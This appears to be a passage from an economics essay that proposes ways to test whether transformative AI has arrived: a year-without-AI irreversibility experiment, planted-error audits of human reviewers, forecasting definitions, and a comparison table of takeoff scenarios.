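Most definitions of transformative AI include irreversibility, which an economist could measure with an experiment. The economist would pick departments at random from a large group of hospitals, banks and government offices, and pay them to work without AI for a year. The departments could hire people, buy older software or change their procedures. The measure of irreversibility would be the percentage by which a department's output in the twelfth month still fell below its output before the experiment.

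The experiment would need to remove every AI product, unlike the Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude, in which other suppliers' models took over within months.

Repeating the experiment would matter more than any single result. If the lasting loss went from 3 to 6 to 12 percent over three rounds, dependence would be growing quickly, and continuing emergence would describe the situation well. Someone who thinks the irreversible change has already happened should expect a large loss in the first round. The experiment could also test whether staff can still do the work by hand, because that skill might disappear years before anyone needs it.

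Acemoglu and Lensman, whose work Chow and colleagues discuss, studied technologies that carry a risk of disaster. They found that if people can't reverse adoption, they should adopt gradually and wait to see what happens. That advice is useful only before adoption has become irreversible, which is a practical reason to find out early whether transformative AI has arrived.

A year-long trial in a single department would give only a lower bound on a country's dependence on AI. The department could hire people who know how to work without AI, but a whole country could not if it had stopped training them.

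### Who makes the final decision?

Counting the decisions that officially belong to software would understate its power, because a person who approves every recommendation is not deciding much. Auditors could measure this by slipping deliberate errors into the recommendations and recording how many the reviewers catch. If *a* is the share of decisions that software makes alone and *c* is the share of planted errors that people catch in the rest, then:

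share of decisions without an effective human check = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose a bank's software settles 40 percent of loan applications by itself and officers review the rest, so people officially still make most of the decisions. If the officers catch 30 percent of the errors planted to test them, the share of applications without an effective check is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82 percent.

The figure needs a comparison, since managers also approve work by people they trust with little scrutiny. Auditors should plant the same errors in recommendations prepared by junior staff. If officers caught 30 percent of those too, they were never much of a check, and AI would have changed only the 40 percent that it decides alone. If they caught 80 percent, AI would have weakened their judgement badly.

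Shehu's account implies a large gap between the two results that widens each year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time directing and checking AI, so they should expect the catch rate not to fall, at least where mistakes are expensive. Of the tests here, only this one bears directly on Shehu's claim. It is also among the cheapest, and a regulator could have three yearly rounds of results by 2030. The planted errors would have to be removed before anyone was refused a loan because of them.

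A large effect in a few banks would mean only that AI had changed banking. With growth at 3 percent, the comparison with the industrial revolution would not be reasonable until auditors found large effects in courts, ministries and armies across many countries, and found that people could no longer reverse them.

### How forecasting questions define the answer

Forecasters have had to define in advance what would count as the arrival of transformative AI, so that someone can eventually resolve the question. Their definitions fall into two groups, and transformative AI can have arrived under one but not the other.

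Definitions based on ability describe a system. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, the main question on general AI requires one system that can do four things:

- hold up for two hours in conversation, with images and audio as well as text, against judges trying to expose it as a machine
- assemble a detailed model car from ordinary written instructions, given suitable robot arms
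- score at least 75 percent in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90 percent on average
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt

The model car requirement may well determine the date. A system could replace most office workers and still leave the question unresolved because it could not handle small parts well enough.

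Definitions based on growth describe changes in the world economy, which statistics can measure. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative, in the case where it doesn't kill everyone, once it makes world GDP grow by more than 30 percent a year. Nordhaus sets the threshold at 20 percent, and Christiano's test is whether output doubles in four years. To meet Chow and colleagues' definition, the growth would also have to be traced to AI.

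World economic growth is still about 3 percent, so none of the growth thresholds has been met. Whether AI was capable enough was still an open question in January 2026. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters then expected "strong AGI" in 2033, while some of FAI's own scholars thought AGI already existed by looser definitions, in systems like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

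Small differences in a question's wording also affect how forecasters react to news. Andrews and Farboodi found that after some model releases, the expected date for one definition of general AI moved later, while forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, suggested that the same releases were mildly good news for AI progress. A headline that "forecasters now expect AGI sooner" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question they answered.

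Some predictions can't be settled. In 2023, supporters of the process version expected AI to have greatly increased the world's output of cognitive work by 2025. That date has passed, but nobody had said how to measure cognitive work or how large an increase would count. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is easier to settle because it lists ten tasks and requires AI to do at least eight of them.

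A question about ability would be most useful alongside the growth figures. If a system meets all four of Metaculus's conditions while the world economy is still growing at 3 percent, a slow takeoff becomes much less likely. If growth has already reached 15 or 20 percent by then, the usual picture of a fast takeoff is wrong. If growth changes little in the five or ten years after a system meets the conditions, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about how slowly even very capable AI spreads.

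### The tests side by side

Slow takeoff, fast takeoff and normal technology are all forms of continuing emergence, but they often differ more from one another than from the already-arrived view. The dates in the table assume that any new experiments begin in 2027.

| Test | Already arrived | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Normal technology | Present reading | Could be decisive by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
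| Gain from 2026 models that never improve | Enough to double output, or growth that lasts | Moderate, since better AI does most of the work | Perhaps as large as the internet's | Large, but spread over decades | Unmeasured; about 4% in European firms using older AI | 2037 |
| Growth and capital's share of income | No agreed prediction | About 19% growth; capital's share climbs by several points a year | Ordinary until the jump | Close to past trends | Ordinary growth; capital's share on its old trend | 2030, for the extreme scenario |
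| Real interest rates | No prediction | Higher, on the standard theory | Higher, if investors see it coming | Little change | 2.91% on ten-year bonds, cause disputed | No date while the sign is in dispute |
| AI revenue | No prediction | Passes $10 trillion a year before growth explodes | Stays below that until the jump | Rises over decades | Very probably above $100 billion | 2029 to 2033 |
| Loss after a year without AI | Large in the first round | Grows quickly from round to round | No firm prediction | Small now, growing slowly | Unmeasured; the Pentagon replaced one supplier in months | 2030 |
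| Planted errors that reviewers miss | Far more with AI than without, and rising | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Little difference where mistakes are costly | Unmeasured | 2030 |
| State of the economy when an AI meets Metaculus's conditions | No prediction | Already growing very fast | Still ordinary, with superintelligence soon after | Still ordinary, and for years afterwards | Question open in January 2026 | About 2033, on the forecast date |
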